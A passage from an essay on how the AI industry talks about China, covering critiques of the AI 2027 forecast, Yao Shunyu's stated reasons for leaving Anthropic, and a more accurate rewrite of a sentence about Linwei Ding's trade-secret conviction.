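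Most of the detailed criticism has been about the dates. The physicist who blogs as titotal, for example, attacked the model behind the authors' timelines. Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, instead argued that the authors were making a frightening outcome more likely by presenting it as almost unavoidable. The authors say they were trying to predict the future accurately, not to recommend it, and they offered prizes for alternative scenarios. Later in 2025, Kokotajlo said he expected events to move more slowly than in the story.

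Huang's objection has some force for espionage in particular. If managers come to think theft by China is inevitable, they may start to see each Chinese colleague as the person who will carry it out, even though the authors warn against that mistake in their own plot.

### Yao Shunyu's reasons for leaving Anthropic

Yao Shunyu, a researcher who studied physics at Tsinghua University in Beijing, left Anthropic in September 2025 after about a year and joined Google DeepMind. (He is not the researcher of the same name who moved from OpenAI to Tencent.) In a blog post the following month, Yao attributed about 40 per cent of his decision to what he called Anthropic's "anti-China statements". He particularly objected to the description of China as an "adversarial nation". He thought most people at Anthropic would disagree with it too, but he did not feel able to stay.

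Yao gave other reasons for the remaining 60 per cent, and one person's account can't show how Chinese researchers in general react to such language. He may have objected to Anthropic's policy as much as to its wording, in which case better wording would not have kept him. Still, "nation" is a poor choice for a company that employs Chinese researchers, because it can mean either a state or a people. A company can restrict sales to firms under Beijing's control and say that it distrusts the Chinese government without suggesting that its own staff belong to an enemy nation.

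Yao left Anthropic for another American laboratory, so China gained nothing from his departure. China would have gained something if he had joined a laboratory in Beijing.

### Rewriting a sentence about Ding

Suppose a politician says, "The Chinese stole Google's AI secrets." The sentence blames more than a billion people for something one man did. It also gives no hint of what he took, whom he meant to benefit, how anyone knows, or what the courts have decided. A more accurate version, as of early December 2026, would be:

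Linwei Ding, then a Google engineer, copied confidential documents about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account in 2022 and 2023. A jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. The evidence of theft included his uploads and his claims to investors that he could copy Google's technology. The judge found that he meant to benefit himself and his start-up, Zhisuan, and overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that he intended or knew that the Chinese government would benefit. Both sides are appealing.

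The new version leaves out Ding's nationality. A longer account could mention it when explaining his trips to China and his plans to build a company there. The new version is also far too long for a headline. "Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets for his start-up" would fit, and would still be accurate if the appeals court restored the espionage convictions.
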